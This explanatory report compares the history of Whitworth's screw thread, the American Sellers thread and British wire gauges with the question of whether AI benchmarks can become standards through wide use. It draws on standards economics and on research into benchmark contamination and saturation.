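# Whitworth's Screw Thread and AI Benchmarks: Can Wide Adoption Make a Standard Before an Official Body Acts?

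## What makes a standard, and what makes it binding

A standard is a specification that many parties use repeatedly so that their products or results match or can be compared. Screw threads are the textbook example. If two workshops cut threads to different patterns, a bolt from one will not fit a nut from the other, and anyone repairing a machine has to return to the shop that made it or cut a new bolt. British engineers had this problem until the manufacturer Joseph Whitworth proposed a common thread in 1841. Firms used his thread for about sixty years before a national standards committee issued it.

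Artificial intelligence has a milder version of the same problem. When a company releases an AI model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, it usually publishes the model's scores on some benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and an evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks run and reported together. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of 56 sampled benchmarks appeared in recent announcements. Of those 56, OpenAI reported only MMLU-Pro for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and Google DeepMind reported only MMLU for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two weeks earlier. Both are multiple-choice exams across many academic subjects, but MMLU-Pro is newer and harder. A score on one does not convert into a score on the other, so a buyer with only those two scores could not tell which model knew more.

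Whitworth's screw thread gained its authority through use. Whether an AI benchmark can do the same before an official body acts depends partly on what counts as a standard, but mostly on what makes people follow one.

### Formal and informal standards

The strictest definition comes from Guide 2, the general vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2004) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, with the aim of achieving the best degree of order in a given context. ISO finished its latest review of the guide in February 2026 and left it in force. By this definition, Whitworth's thread was not a standard for its first sixty years, which is odd given how many workshops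 were cutting it.

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi present alongside it a wider definition, given by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli in 2011. It defines international standards as rules from expert bodies that prescribe the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product, whether by law or in fact. This includes rules from business consortia and open-source communities, but it still requires an expert body, and Whitworth was a single manufacturer. The definition at the head of this section does not specify who must create a standard, so this report uses two narrower terms to make that distinction. A de facto standard is a specification that most of a field follows in practice, without a decision by a recognised standards body. A consensus standard is one that a recognised body has approved after a formal process open to the interested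 parties.

Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, describe four ways to set a standard. A government agency with sole authority may write the specification. Several agencies may compete until one specification wins the market, or private designs may compete, as Blu-ray did against its rival disc format. The winner in both cases is a de facto standard. Finally, the interested parties may negotiate a consensus standard in a recognised private organisation. Such organisations work through technical committees and adopt a text by supermajority. Firms dominate them, and non-commercial interests tend to have few seats, so the consensus is largely among producers and their business customers.

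ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) allows that private specifications may be perfectly valid for their purpose, but objects that they lack the disciplines of the formal process. Critics of that process usually complain that it takes too long. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) calls it "painfully slow" when the parties want different outcomes. By contrast, Yates and Murphy's *Engineering rules* (2019) credits the engineers' committees that began work in the 1880s with producing standards much sooner than the market would have.

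Both can be right, and a simple game in *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) helps show when. Two firms each have a favourite design. Each earns B if they adopt different designs and C, which is larger, if they adopt the same one. The firm whose favourite wins earns an extra D. If D is near zero, the firms can agree in one meeting. If D is large, both still want agreement, but each holds out for its own design. A committee is therefore likely to be quick when its members care little which design wins, and slow when a developer would gain from being measured on one test rather than another.

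### Fit, measurement and pass marks

*The Economics of Standardization* (Swann, 2010) lists eight jobs that standards do, from reducing variety to protecting the environment. The economist Paul David's shorter 1987 list, cited in *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (Tassey, 1999), has the three that matter for threads and benchmarks.

A compatibility standard makes parts fit together. Farrell and Simcoe's first example is the thread size of nuts and bolts. Büthe and Mattli give an example of what can happen without such a standard. When a great fire burned through Baltimore, fire companies came from as far away as New York but mostly stood idle because their hoses would not connect to the city's hydrants.

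A measurement standard makes results comparable. Tassey observes that buyers and sellers without an accepted test method argue over whether the product performs as claimed, and the cost of arguing is added to the price. An AI benchmark is such a standard, and it works only if everyone runs the same version. *AusClinBench* (2026), which scores language models against Australian clinical policy, went through six releases between July and October 2026. Two of them changed the scoring of some items, so a score from the first release cannot be compared with one from the latest.

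A minimum-quality standard sets the lowest quality that is acceptable in a product. Tassey's example is motor oil. A carmaker specifies the least lubrication that a new engine will tolerate, and oil companies then compete on price at that level or sell something better. A benchmark sets no such minimum. If a hospital bought only models that score at least 80% on a clinical test, it would be turning a measurement standard into a minimum-quality standard, perhaps without asking the people who wrote the test whether 80% is a meaningful threshold.

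The difference between fit and measurement matters for the comparison with Whitworth because a bolt with the wrong thread won't fit, whereas a model runs just as well if nobody has tested it on the usual benchmarks. Roberts and Ziosi, writing about standards bodies, argue that companies adopt interconnection standards with little prompting because they gain from them directly, while standards that protect other people from harm usually need a push from regulators, customers or reputation. They add that AI companies need little technical interoperability with one another. A safety benchmark therefore lacks the mechanical necessity that helped the screw thread spread.

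### Five sources of pressure

A specification is binding when law, contract, liability or purchasing rules create serious consequences for ignoring it. Being a standard does not by itself make it binding. As Büthe and Mattli stress, compliance is voluntary until a law or regulation uses the standard as its technical basis.

The plainest way to make a standard binding is for a legislature or regulator to write it into law, or refer to it there, so that ignoring it is unlawful. Roberts and Ziosi describe the practice as widespread, since it spares governments the work of drafting technical detail. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members of the World Trade Organization to base their technical rules on international standards where possible, with broad exceptions for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate. This gives an ISO standard an initial advantage over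 a university's benchmark.

The EU's AI Act relies on a gentler device in European law, the presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a product meets the standard, the law presumes that it also meets the legal duties the standard covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to assemble its own proof of compliance, which the authorities may reject.

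Contracts and purchasing rules can make a standard binding without legislation. Large buyers, including government agencies, may make compliance a condition of the order. A supplier who refuses loses the sale, and one who agrees but doesn't comply breaches the contract. In some industries, a single dominant customer can get a whole supply chain to comply by demanding certificates. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because companies in every sector use the same models and no single buyer has much leverage over the developers.

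A de facto standard can acquire legal weight through negligence suits, even if no official body has adopted it. The court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a test that most of the industry runs is evidence of what reasonable care involves. That weight is uncertain, because a court may find the customary test too lax or excuse a developer who had good reason to skip it.

The last source, commercial pressure, is not binding in the strict sense because nobody can enforce it. Customers and investors expect to see a particular score, and a company that leaves it out will face questions. This pressure can still create the wide use that lawmakers, purchasers and courts later rely on. It may also draw companies away from formal standards. In 50 interviews with AI standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi heard that firms were slow to adopt international AI standards partly because other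 documents already covered the same topics, including benchmarks from the engineering consortium MLCommons that often function much like formal standards.

### Staying with an early choice

Once a standard has spread, four economic ideas help to explain why it stays.

A network effect is the benefit each user of a standard gets when others use it too. Klemperer's example is the telephone, which is worth more to every subscriber as more people join.

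A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to move to another standard. A workshop that changes its screw thread needs new taps and dies, and its stock of parts no longer fits. Users who change benchmarks mainly lose the ability to compare new results with old ones. When *AusClinBench* rewrote nine questions in September 2026, for example, it had to run all 25 models on them again.

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of past choices and not only on present merits. Puffert's *Path dependence* gives railway gauge as an example. George Stephenson built his railways 4 feet 8½ inches wide because he knew that width from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes still use it, although most engineers would have chosen a broader gauge.

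Lock-in occurs when users stay with a standard, even if a better one exists, because no one gains by switching on their own. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, trace it to switching costs and network effects, which can tie a whole market to its early choices. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, used a formal model to show that chance events can decide which technology wins, and that the winner need not be the efficient one.

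Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with something inferior. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people who can foresee a better outcome have every reason to organise the move to it and can profit by doing so. Puffert replies that people lack that foresight when a product is new and unproven, which is roughly the position of a developer choosing among new AI tests. Klemperer adds that early adopters' preferences count for more than those of later adopters, which is a worry if the first users of a benchmark picked it for convenience.

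A developer can report results on ten benchmarks at once, which Farrell and Simcoe would call multi-homing, the use of several incompatible systems side by side. Screw threads mostly don't allow this. Adding a new benchmark is much easier than abandoning an old one, so lock-in ought to be weaker for benchmarks than for threads.

### How a benchmark loses its value

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the benchmark GSM8K as an example. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Validity can fail between the ability and the task or between the task and the metric. For instance, problems from an exam that forbids calculators use convenient numbers, so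 success on them does not predict success with awkward ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one check, which is whether scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning correlate with each other, and do so more strongly than with scores on tests of something else. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity.

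Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) explains that it inflates scores because models memorise what they have seen. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several causes, including copied test files, blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions, and deliberate training on the test. All of these are more likely when a benchmark is popular. The analogy with Whitworth fails here, because wide use made his thread more valuable without degrading it.

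A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, more often in older ones. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index nears 1 as the top models become indistinguishable.

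The share of one half deserves some caution because it depends on how Akhtar and colleagues account for test size. They deliberately reduce its influence by using the square root of the number of questions. If a test has 10,000 questions and the top and fifth models score 90% and 88%, they count only 100 questions. The standard error is then 4.4 points and the index is 0.82, which they class as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions counted, the index is practically zero. When they tried the full count on their own data, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same class. They also report that keeping test questions private did little to prevent saturation, but this finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

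A specification can therefore be widely used, legally binding and poor, in any combination. To see how these properties came together in a particular case, it helps to ask four things:

1. Who adopted it? A navy or a large railway brings its suppliers along, which a scattering of small users cannot do.
2. Who controls it? Somebody has to be able to correct mistakes, and the same person may be able to change the rules to suit a friend.
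3. What makes others follow? It may be physical fit, one of the legal or contractual routes, or only the expectations of customers.
4. How can it be replaced? The answer turns on what users would lose by moving, and on whether anyone is willing to move first.

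## Whitworth's thread in Britain, 1841 to 1905

In 1841 Joseph Whitworth, a Manchester toolmaker, read his paper *On an uniform System of Screw Threads* to the Institution of Civil Engineers. His main example was the repair shops of railways and steamship companies, which handled engines from many makers. Because the makers used different threads, a shop had to keep several sets of taps, which cut a thread inside a hole, and dies, which cut one on a rod. Whitworth argued that if every engine followed one system, a single set of taps and dies would do for all repairs.

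### An average of English bolts

The pitch of a thread is the distance along the bolt from one ridge to the next. Engineers often express pitch as a number of threads per inch. The depth of a thread is the distance from the top of a ridge to the bottom of the groove, and its form is the shape of the ridge in cross-section.

Whitworth wanted power, strength and durability from a thread, and these conflict. A finer pitch moves the nut less with each turn, so the same effort on the spanner clamps the joint harder, but the smaller ridges wear out sooner. A deeper thread gives the nut more to grip but leaves a thinner core to carry the load. Engineers couldn't calculate the right thread because they didn't know exactly how much of each quality an engine needed. Whitworth admitted that any standard must be "in a great measure arbitrary", and he thought this might explain why none existed.

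So he took an average. Some years before the paper, his firm had collected bolts from the principal workshops throughout England and observed the average thread at each diameter. He chose a few diameters as fixed points, then set the sizes between them so as to avoid small fractions in the number of threads per inch. Above one inch he often gave two neighbouring sizes the same pitch, for the same reason. He later extended the scale to six inches. A few sizes show how the proportions change along it:

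| Diameter (inches) | Threads per inch | Pitch (inches) | Pitch as a fraction of diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 20 | 0.050 | 1/5 |
| ½ | 12 | 0.083 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.125 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 4½ | 0.222 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.333 | 1/12 |
| 6 | 2½ | 0.400 | 1/15 |

No simple rule produces the last column. Popular handbooks told mechanics to divide the diameter by eight to find the pitch. Charles Holtzapffel pointed out in *Measures And Relative Strengths Of The Screws Part 6* that this rule agrees with Whitworth's table at one inch but is wrong at both ends of it. Holtzapffel, whose family of London toolmakers had once employed Whitworth, liked the system but doubted that it could ever become universal.

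Thread depth varied from shop to shop even more than pitch. Whitworth expressed depth by the angle between the two sides of the thread. The angle averaged about 55 degrees in one-inch bolts and was nearly the same at other diameters, so he used 55 degrees for all sizes.

A one-inch Whitworth bolt has 8 threads per inch, so its pitch is 0.125 inch. If the sides of the thread ran straight until they met at 55 degrees, they would form a sharp ridge 0.120 inch high. Whitworth rounded off a sixth of that height at the top and another sixth at the bottom, which leaves two-thirds, or about 0.080 inch. The US Bureau of Standards' *Important European Screw Thread Systems and Dimensions of Bolt and Screw Heads* (1919) gives the depth of any Whitworth thread as 0.640327 times the pitch and the radius of the rounding as 0.137329 times the pitch, which is about 0.017 inch on this bolt. The groove takes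 0.080 inch from each side, so the solid core is 0.84 inch in diameter and keeps about 71% of the bolt's cross-section.

Few workshops of 1841 could have held to such figures. In its 1888 obituary of Whitworth, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, the Institution of Civil Engineers recalled that around 1840 a good workman did well to get a shaft right to 1/32 of an inch. That is more than a third of the depth of the thread on a one-inch bolt, so two shops could follow the same table and still produce a nut and a bolt that jammed. Whitworth knew of this problem, which he blamed on the imperfect tackle in general use, and he recommended standard gauges for both diameters and threads.

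Whitworth made two arguments for the average. The first was diplomatic, that workshops that would never adopt a rival's thread might all accept a middle value "for the sake of common advantage". An average reduces the winner's extra gain, which is D in Farrell and Simcoe's game, because no workshop's own thread is chosen and almost every workshop has to change its thread a little. Whitworth himself still stood to gain more than the others, because he made screwing tackle for a living.

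His other argument was that the average would probably be close to the best thread for practical purposes. This is reasonable if each workshop had learned separately from its own broken bolts. But averaging can't correct for what the workshops had in common, which here included their materials. According to Grace's Guide, Whitworth's dimensions suited the wrought iron, cast iron and brass of the day, but when engineers turned to steel they found that finer pitches made a stronger bolt.

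### The cost of keeping old tackle

The members who discussed the paper approved of the idea, but two had reservations. A Mr Field, presumably Joshua Field of Maudslay, Sons & Field, said the late Henry Maudslay had made the first attempt at uniform threads. Maudslay had run the best-known engineering workshop in London, and Whitworth had trained there. But Whitworth had just told the meeting that nobody seemed to have tried to make threads uniform. Both men could be right if Maudslay had unified the threads of his own products and Whitworth meant the whole trade. The Institution's president credited Maudslay with the great improvements in the screw and thanked Whitworth for bringing the subject before the meeting.

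A Mr Seaward agreed with Field about Maudslay and raised the more serious objection. He thought the plan was good but would be hard to carry out in long-established works, because they already owned very large stocks of screwing tackle.

Holtzapffel explained that those stocks were such an obstacle because a firm that adopted a new thread still had to keep its old taps and dies to repair the machines it had already sold. His own family's firm was an extreme case. His father had made the first of its twelve standard pitches between 1794 and 1800, without a lathe that would have let him choose them exactly. When measured many years later, they were 6.58 threads per inch, 8.25, 9.45 and so on. The firm had built up at least a hundred varieties of taps, dies and related tools around these pitches.

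Holtzapffel added that most bolts only have to match their own nuts. He thought it hardly mattered whether a three-quarter-inch bolt had 9 or 11 threads to the inch, as long as its nut had the same number. He advised new factories to adopt Whitworth's scale, or one like it, but judged it perhaps "needless and hopeless" to try to make any system absolutely universal.

The switching cost was high, and the network effect reached only those who exchanged parts with others. A maker whose customers came back to it for every spare could keep using 9.45 threads per inch indefinitely, but a railway that repaired engines from a dozen makers needed a common thread. One would therefore expect the thread to spread first through new works and large repair shops, and last through old firms with captive customers.

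### Who adopted it, and on what evidence

The named early adopters fit this expectation. According to Whitworth's obituary in *Engineering*, which Grace's Guide reprints, the royal dockyard at Woolwich and the workshops of the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company both adopted the system in 1841. The Institution of Civil Engineers wrote in its obituary that by 1841 many railways used the thread exclusively, as did some of the largest engineering works in England and Scotland. Admirers wrote both obituaries more than forty years later. The claims about Woolwich and the steamship company are better evidence because they give a date for particular workshops, whereas the Institution did not name the railways. Grace's Guide nevertheless gives railway companies the main credit for the thread's wide acceptance, which is likely enough given what they had to repair.

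Whitworth told the 1841 meeting that his system had "already been widely extended". He had an interest in saying so, but his audience were engineers who could have contradicted him, and Field and Seaward, who disputed other points, apparently did not challenge this claim. So it seems the thread was already on sale and spreading before his paper publicised it.

His tools are the most likely explanation. Whitworth patented screw-cutting apparatus in 1834, and Grace's Guide, in its history of his company, notes an 1842 description of another patented tool, a guide screw stock for cutting external threads. An engineering journal published the thread's dimensions in December 1841, so anyone could copy them. The Science Museum Group's *Four 7/8" diameter 9 t.p.i. screwing taps, for nut fastener manufacture* describes a set from the 1850s, and their 9 threads per inch matches the 1841 table for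 that diameter. The Science Museum Group's *Joseph Whitworth & Co. catalogue of Screwing Apparatus* records that by 1872 the firm was issuing a sales list of such tools under the name "Whitworth Screw Thread". The taps and catalogue are good evidence that he sold the tools and kept the pitch steady, but they don't establish how many workshops bought them.

In Cantrell and Cookson's *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (2002), the historian Angus Buchanan attributes the thread's success to the authority Whitworth gained from his practical and commercial achievements. Whitworth showed twenty-three machines at the Great Exhibition of 1851, where most makers showed one. Even Field had praised his screwing tackle. A workshop that bought Whitworth's taps because they were the best available would have acquired his thread with them, whether or not it cared about uniformity.

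Whitworth had little control over what people did with his thread. A Mr Chidson of Liverpool, whose work Holtzapffel admired, made his own taps from a quarter of an inch to one inch according to Whitworth's table. He then drew up a second series for small screws, with finer pitches and an angle of 45 degrees. Nobody had the authority to approve Chidson's series or tell him to drop it. Holtzapffel compared the series with his own firm's screws and found about a third of the pitches nearly identical, a third slightly coarser and the rest slightly finer.

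The most famous story about Whitworth's standards dates from 1855, during the Crimean War. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers wrote in its 1887 obituary of Whitworth that British firms had produced engines for ninety gunboats in ninety days. Each firm made ninety copies of one or more parts, which were then assembled without further fitting. The obituarist believed that only the general adoption of Whitworth's standards had made this possible. The institution now tells the story as an example that Whitworth himself gave, so it may have started with the person it most favours. It is also as much about his gauges as his threads, since pistons and cylinders have to fit too. Still, it is hard to see how several firms could have divided the work this way unless their bolts matched. If the outline is true, some of the leading engine builders were using a common thread by 1855, at least for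 that order.

### Was it universal by 1858?

IMechE states that Whitworth's threads were in universal use by 1858. The claim can be traced to Whitworth himself, who, according to the civil engineers' obituary, recorded the "universal adoption" of his system seventeen years after the paper. Later writers seem to have repeated his judgment as fact. The Science Museum Group's description of the taps goes further, stating that the thread had become a British Standards Institute specification by 1860, about forty years before any national committee existed to issue one.

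Whitworth's table included no screws smaller than a quarter of an inch. In 1884 the British Association for the Advancement of Science recommended a different system for those sizes, so an instrument maker could follow its advice without using Whitworth's thread at all. According to the Bureau of Standards, the Association adapted a Swiss series that a Professor Thury had based on watch and instrument screws, with a thread angle of 47.5 degrees.

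Pipes were another gap in the thread's adoption. Hulme (1905), a member of the national committee then examining screw threads, reported on its work to the Institute of Marine Engineers in *The Work of the Standards Committee*. In the discussion, nearly half a century after the thread's supposed universal adoption, W. McLaren, a vice-president of the institute, complained that even highly regarded makers varied a great deal in their pipe threads, at least above two inches.

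The evidence is much better for ordinary bolts. Fidler, in *Whitworth's Standard Thread Screws*, tells builders that manufacturers "now generally" cut screws for bolts and nuts to Whitworth's standard. He adds that being able to interchange them is an immense advantage when a bolt is lost or broken. Buchanan, who is more careful about the date than the obituarists, says that the thread entered general engineering practice within Whitworth's lifetime, which ended in 1887. "General" is about right for bolts of a quarter of an inch and larger, and that is enough to make the thread a de facto standard.

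### Law, contracts and the Board of Trade

None of these accounts mentions a law or quotes a contract that required anyone to use the thread. Judging from what buyers needed, some contracts probably did require it. A dockyard whose fitters had Whitworth tackle would want Whitworth bolts from its suppliers, and an order for ninety sets of matching engines must have settled the thread somehow. The pressure described in the accounts was practical, because a bolt with an unusual thread was a nuisance to whoever had to replace it.

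One apparent exception is the Board of Trade, the government department then responsible for weights and measures. IMechE writes that the Board officially adopted Whitworth's screw threads in 1880. But the older sources refer to his gauges, which were accurately sized steel cylinders and rings for checking diameters. The civil engineers' obituary of 1888 says an Order in Council made these gauges Board of Trade standards in 1881, and Buchanan gives the same year for their adoption. A later schedule of length standards in the London Gazette (1907) also suggests that the Board adopted the gauges rather than the threads. It includes external gauges, internal gauges and pieces for testing wire gauges, with permitted errors as small as 0.00005 inch, but no screw threads.

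The story that the thread was officially adopted in 1880 therefore seems to confuse two of Whitworth's inventions. The distinction matters because the story implies that the state endorsed the thread a generation before the engineers' committee did. The Board adopted a means of checking whether a rod was really an inch thick, which would have helped anyone making Whitworth bolts but did not require anyone to make them.

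### Wire gauges, where the state did step in

After his success with screw threads, Whitworth tried to set a standard for wire and failed. Wire merchants described thickness by a gauge number, and the same number could mean different thicknesses on different gauges. One count from the period put the number of gauges at fifty-five, forty-five of them for wire made and sold in the United Kingdom.

In 1857, as president of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, Whitworth proposed a simple decimal wire gauge to end the confusion. Fidler explains in *Whitworth's Standard Wire Gauge* that each wire's number is its thickness in thousandths of an inch, so No. 10 wire is 0.010 inch thick and No. 60 is 0.060. On the older Birmingham gauge, the numbers went up as the wire got thinner. Whitworth's firm made gauges to his system for decades, including a set from between 1869 and 1897 described in the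 Science Museum Group's *Whitworth standard wire gauge*, but Britain never accepted the system as its standard.

By then Whitworth had more prestige than in 1841, and his wire gauge was more logical than his thread, so there must be some other reason the gauge failed. There are two plausible explanations. The first is that he hadn't based the gauge on an average of existing practice, as he had the thread. Many workshops already cut threads close to his, but the whole wire trade would have had to learn new numbers to use the decimal gauge.

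The second concerns the difference between fit and measurement. A wire gauge is a measurement standard. Wire of an unfamiliar number still carries a current or holds up a fence, and a merchant can keep several gauges and convert between them. The pressure to agree was therefore weaker than with bolts, and in this respect AI benchmarks are more like wire gauges than screw threads.

Negotiation did not settle the matter quickly either. Velkar's *Markets standards and transactions* dates the contest between rival proposals to 1878 to 1883. Telegraph engineers and the Birmingham Chamber of Commerce each wanted their own list of sizes. The English wire manufacturers, facing heavy competition from Germany, opposed both and proposed another, which they said reflected how they actually drew wire. By 1882 the parties seemed no closer to agreement, and the Board of Trade had to arbitrate a compromise.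 The resulting gauge was very different from Whitworth's.

The government then gave the compromise legal force through an Order in Council, a decree ministers make in the monarch's name. The London Gazette printed the order of 23 August 1883, made under the Weights and Measures Act of 1878, and the new gauge became the legal standard on 1 March 1884, according to sdiy.info's *Standard wire gauge*. In July 1914, another order made the Birmingham Gauge a Board of Trade standard as well, which left Britain with more than one official gauge (London Gazette, 1914).

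In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, the wire makers had a large D, meaning that each party cared a great deal about whose sizes won. Whitworth had kept D small for threads by using an average. A private standard spread without the state for threads, where the choice was nearly arbitrary and a mismatch caused immediate trouble, but failed for wire, where the choice affected people's businesses and a mismatch was only confusing.

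### The Engineering Standards Committee

No recognised body had yet considered the thread when the Engineering Standards Committee began work in April 1901. Five professional institutions supported the committee, representing civil, mechanical and electrical engineers, naval architects, and the iron and steel industry. Their representatives formed a main committee, which chose the subjects and had to approve every report. By March 1905, Hulme counted 12 sectional committees and 23 sub-committees under it, with 255 members in all.

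The institutions, the railway companies, the leading engineering firms and the government provided the money. The government made its grant depend on how much industry subscribed, and the Board of Trade appointed a representative to the committee that supervised the grant. The state thus contributed to a project that engineers ran.

In October 1902, after starting on other subjects, the main committee discussed screw threads and asked its existing committees whether threads warranted a separate committee. The answers were favourable, and it appointed a Committee on Screw Threads and Limit Gauges on 13 February 1903. The new committee first met on 21 April. It spent its earliest meetings on definitions, because engineers in different districts used the same terms with different meanings, and it needed agreed terms before it could send questions to the trade.

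In his account of the process, Hulme regretted missing many of the meetings, which took place in business hours, though members received the reports and could send in their approval or dissent. He was also surprised by how firmly the manufacturers held to their own ideas. Each seemed to think that a standards committee should adopt its whole system. The same conditions had stalled the wire trade for years.

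The threads committee nevertheless finished within two years of its first meeting, so the sixty-year delay was in forming a committee. On 27 March 1905 Hulme told the marine engineers that its work was not yet complete. BSI's *Report on BS screw threads* (1905) is dated 1 April, five days later. The committee's speed fits Yates and Murphy's view that the early engineering committees could work fast. It probably helped that members with competing systems had an obvious choice to agree on for the central question, the thread for ordinary bolts.

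A newspaper reported in May 1905 that the committee was "averse to any serious changes in the Whitworth standard". The committee kept the 55-degree angle, the rounded ridges and the series of pitches, and the thread now had an official name, British Standard Whitworth. The committee also kept the Whitworth form for pipes, with a few modifications, and recommended adding a series of finer threads. At this point the thread became a consensus standard, though very little changed for someone cutting ordinary bolts.

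The committee's larger task was the other half of its name, limit gauges. A limit gauge checks that a part's size is within set limits by having one end that must fit the part and another that must not. Whitworth's table gave the ideal size of each bolt but not how far a real bolt could depart from it. In his day a gauge fixed a single exact size, and the Science Museum Group notes in its description of his wire gauges that engineers had not yet established the idea of limits on acceptable error.

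The Bureau of Standards illustrates the later British rules with a quarter-inch bolt. Its outside diameter may not exceed 0.2500 inch but may be up to about 0.0018 inch smaller. This permitted variation is the tolerance. The corresponding diameter in the nut must be at least 0.2505 inch, which leaves a gap of at least 0.0005 inch around the largest acceptable bolt, measured across the diameter. This minimum gap is the allowance. With such limits, two factories that had never dealt with each other could make parts that reliably fitted together, and a buyer had clear grounds for rejecting a bad bolt.

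These rules seem to have taken longer than the dimensions. The Bureau says the 1905 report gave the essential dimensions of the series, and lists the British report on limit gauges for screw threads under 1913. Some on the committee may have felt little urgency. Hulme had seen the measuring instruments at the National Physical Laboratory and thought them far too fine for ordinary commercial work.

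The chairman of Hulme's meeting, J. E. Elmslie, worried about standardising too much. He described three express locomotives that the London to Brighton line had built, each larger and more powerful than the last. If the company had made the first one its standard, he asked, would it ever have built the second? He wanted standards for materials and for details such as pipe flanges and screws, but thought that standard locomotives would stop progress. By that reasoning, a bolt was safe to standardise because the demands on it hardly changed. However, steel had already changed the demands on Whitworth's thread somewhat since 1841.

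## The rival American thread and the end of Whitworth's, 1864 to 1965

When the British committee gave Whitworth's thread an official name in 1905, much of American industry had been using a different thread for about twenty years. William Sellers of Philadelphia proposed it in April 1864 in a paper to the city's Franklin Institute, America's leading forum for mechanical engineering, of which he was president. *The United States Standard Screw Threads*, a short history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, credits Whitworth's success in Britain with inspiring him. American machinery makers were then using various "mongrel" threads, and Sellers tried to improve on Whitworth's thread rather than urging them to adopt it.

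### A thread for ordinary mechanics

Sellers set the angle between the thread's sides at 60 degrees instead of Whitworth's 55, and he flattened the ridges and grooves that Whitworth had rounded. ASME explains that ordinary mechanics and machinists found the 60-degree profile easier to cut. Sixty degrees is the angle of an equilateral triangle, which anyone can draw with a pair of compasses, whereas Whitworth's 55 degrees was only an average. The flats were also easier to make, according to Bolt Science's *Information on Screw Threads*, because a mechanic could grind the tip of a cutting tool flat with little trouble, while a Whitworth thread needed a tiny, accurate curve.

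The National Screw Thread Commission (1921), a US government body that later adopted Sellers's design, gives the width of each flat as one-eighth of the pitch. If the sides of a 60-degree thread extended until they met, the height of the ridge would be 0.866 times the pitch. The flats remove an eighth of that height from the top and another eighth from the bottom, which leaves a depth of about 0.65 times the pitch. On a one-inch bolt, which has 8 threads per inch in both systems, Sellers's thread is 0.081 inch deep and Whitworth's is 0.080.

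Both bolts therefore have nearly the same solid core and are about equally strong under a steady pull. Whitworth's rounded groove is better under repeated loads, because cracks tend to start at sharp corners, but a bolt had this advantage only if the workshop could cut the curve.

### Twelve threads or thirteen

Sellers's pitches were mostly the same as Whitworth's. According to Rustmag's *Threads & Thread Systems*, the only exception up to a diameter of 1½ inches is the half-inch bolt, which has 12 threads per inch in Whitworth's system and 13 in Sellers's. A nut for such a bolt is roughly half an inch deep, so it holds six Whitworth threads or six and a half Sellers threads. A Whitworth nut on a Sellers bolt of this size would be half a pitch out of step by its far end, and it jams well before that.

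The other sizes were close enough to be confusing. In the early 1920s the Bureau of Standards found that makers could get the two threads to screw together at most sizes by changing the diameters slightly and leaving the angles alone. An American bolt would then work well in a Whitworth nut, because the nut's ridges would press near the base of the bolt's. A Whitworth bolt in an American nut would put two or three times as much stress on the nut's thread, which might fail. Fitters would have had to know which country each bolt came from, and a mistake might not show until the nut stripped, which is arguably worse than the nut jamming as it went on.

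### The Institute, the Navy and the railroads

On 15 December 1864 a special committee of the Franklin Institute endorsed Sellers's system. The Institute then lobbied the Army, the Navy and the master mechanics of the largest railroads. It couldn't require anyone to use the new thread, but it had chosen customers who could press their suppliers to adopt it. Whitworth's thread had spread largely with his tools, without such a campaign.

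The U.S. Navy set up a board on screw threads, and the government printed its *Report of board to recommend standard gauge for bolts, nuts, and screw-threads* in 1868. Machinery's Handbook, a standard reference for machinists, dates the Navy's adoption of the thread to the same year. An MIT News article on Yates and Murphy's history of standards names the Pennsylvania Railroad as the other important early backer. The National Screw Thread Commission mainly credits the railroads in general, which needed standard threads to develop their lines and equipment. Railway repair shops had been Whitworth's main example in 1841, so the two threads seem to have owed their success to much the same customers.

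Other firms were less willing. The historian Stephen Mihm, in *The Nuts and Bolts of Modernity*, writes that screw threads varied wildly between places and firms, and that the Sellers standard ran into "remarkable roadblocks". Competition between firms seemed to stand in the way, as one would expect if a maker with an unusual thread could keep the repair trade for its own machines. In Mihm's account, overcoming the resistance took an elaborate coalition of interest groups.

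ASME dates the American thread's widespread use to the 1880s, about twenty years after the paper. Whitworth had claimed universal adoption of his own thread after seventeen years. Even if he exaggerated, there is little sign that a formal endorsement and a navy's custom made the American thread spread faster, though the United States was a much larger country and its workshops were further apart.

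### Finer threads for motor cars

Both national threads were too coarse for some of the machines that came later. The National Screw Thread Commission reports that the American Sellers series did not fully suit cars, machine tools or instruments. The Society of Automotive Engineers therefore recommended finer pitches, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers added a series of small machine screws.

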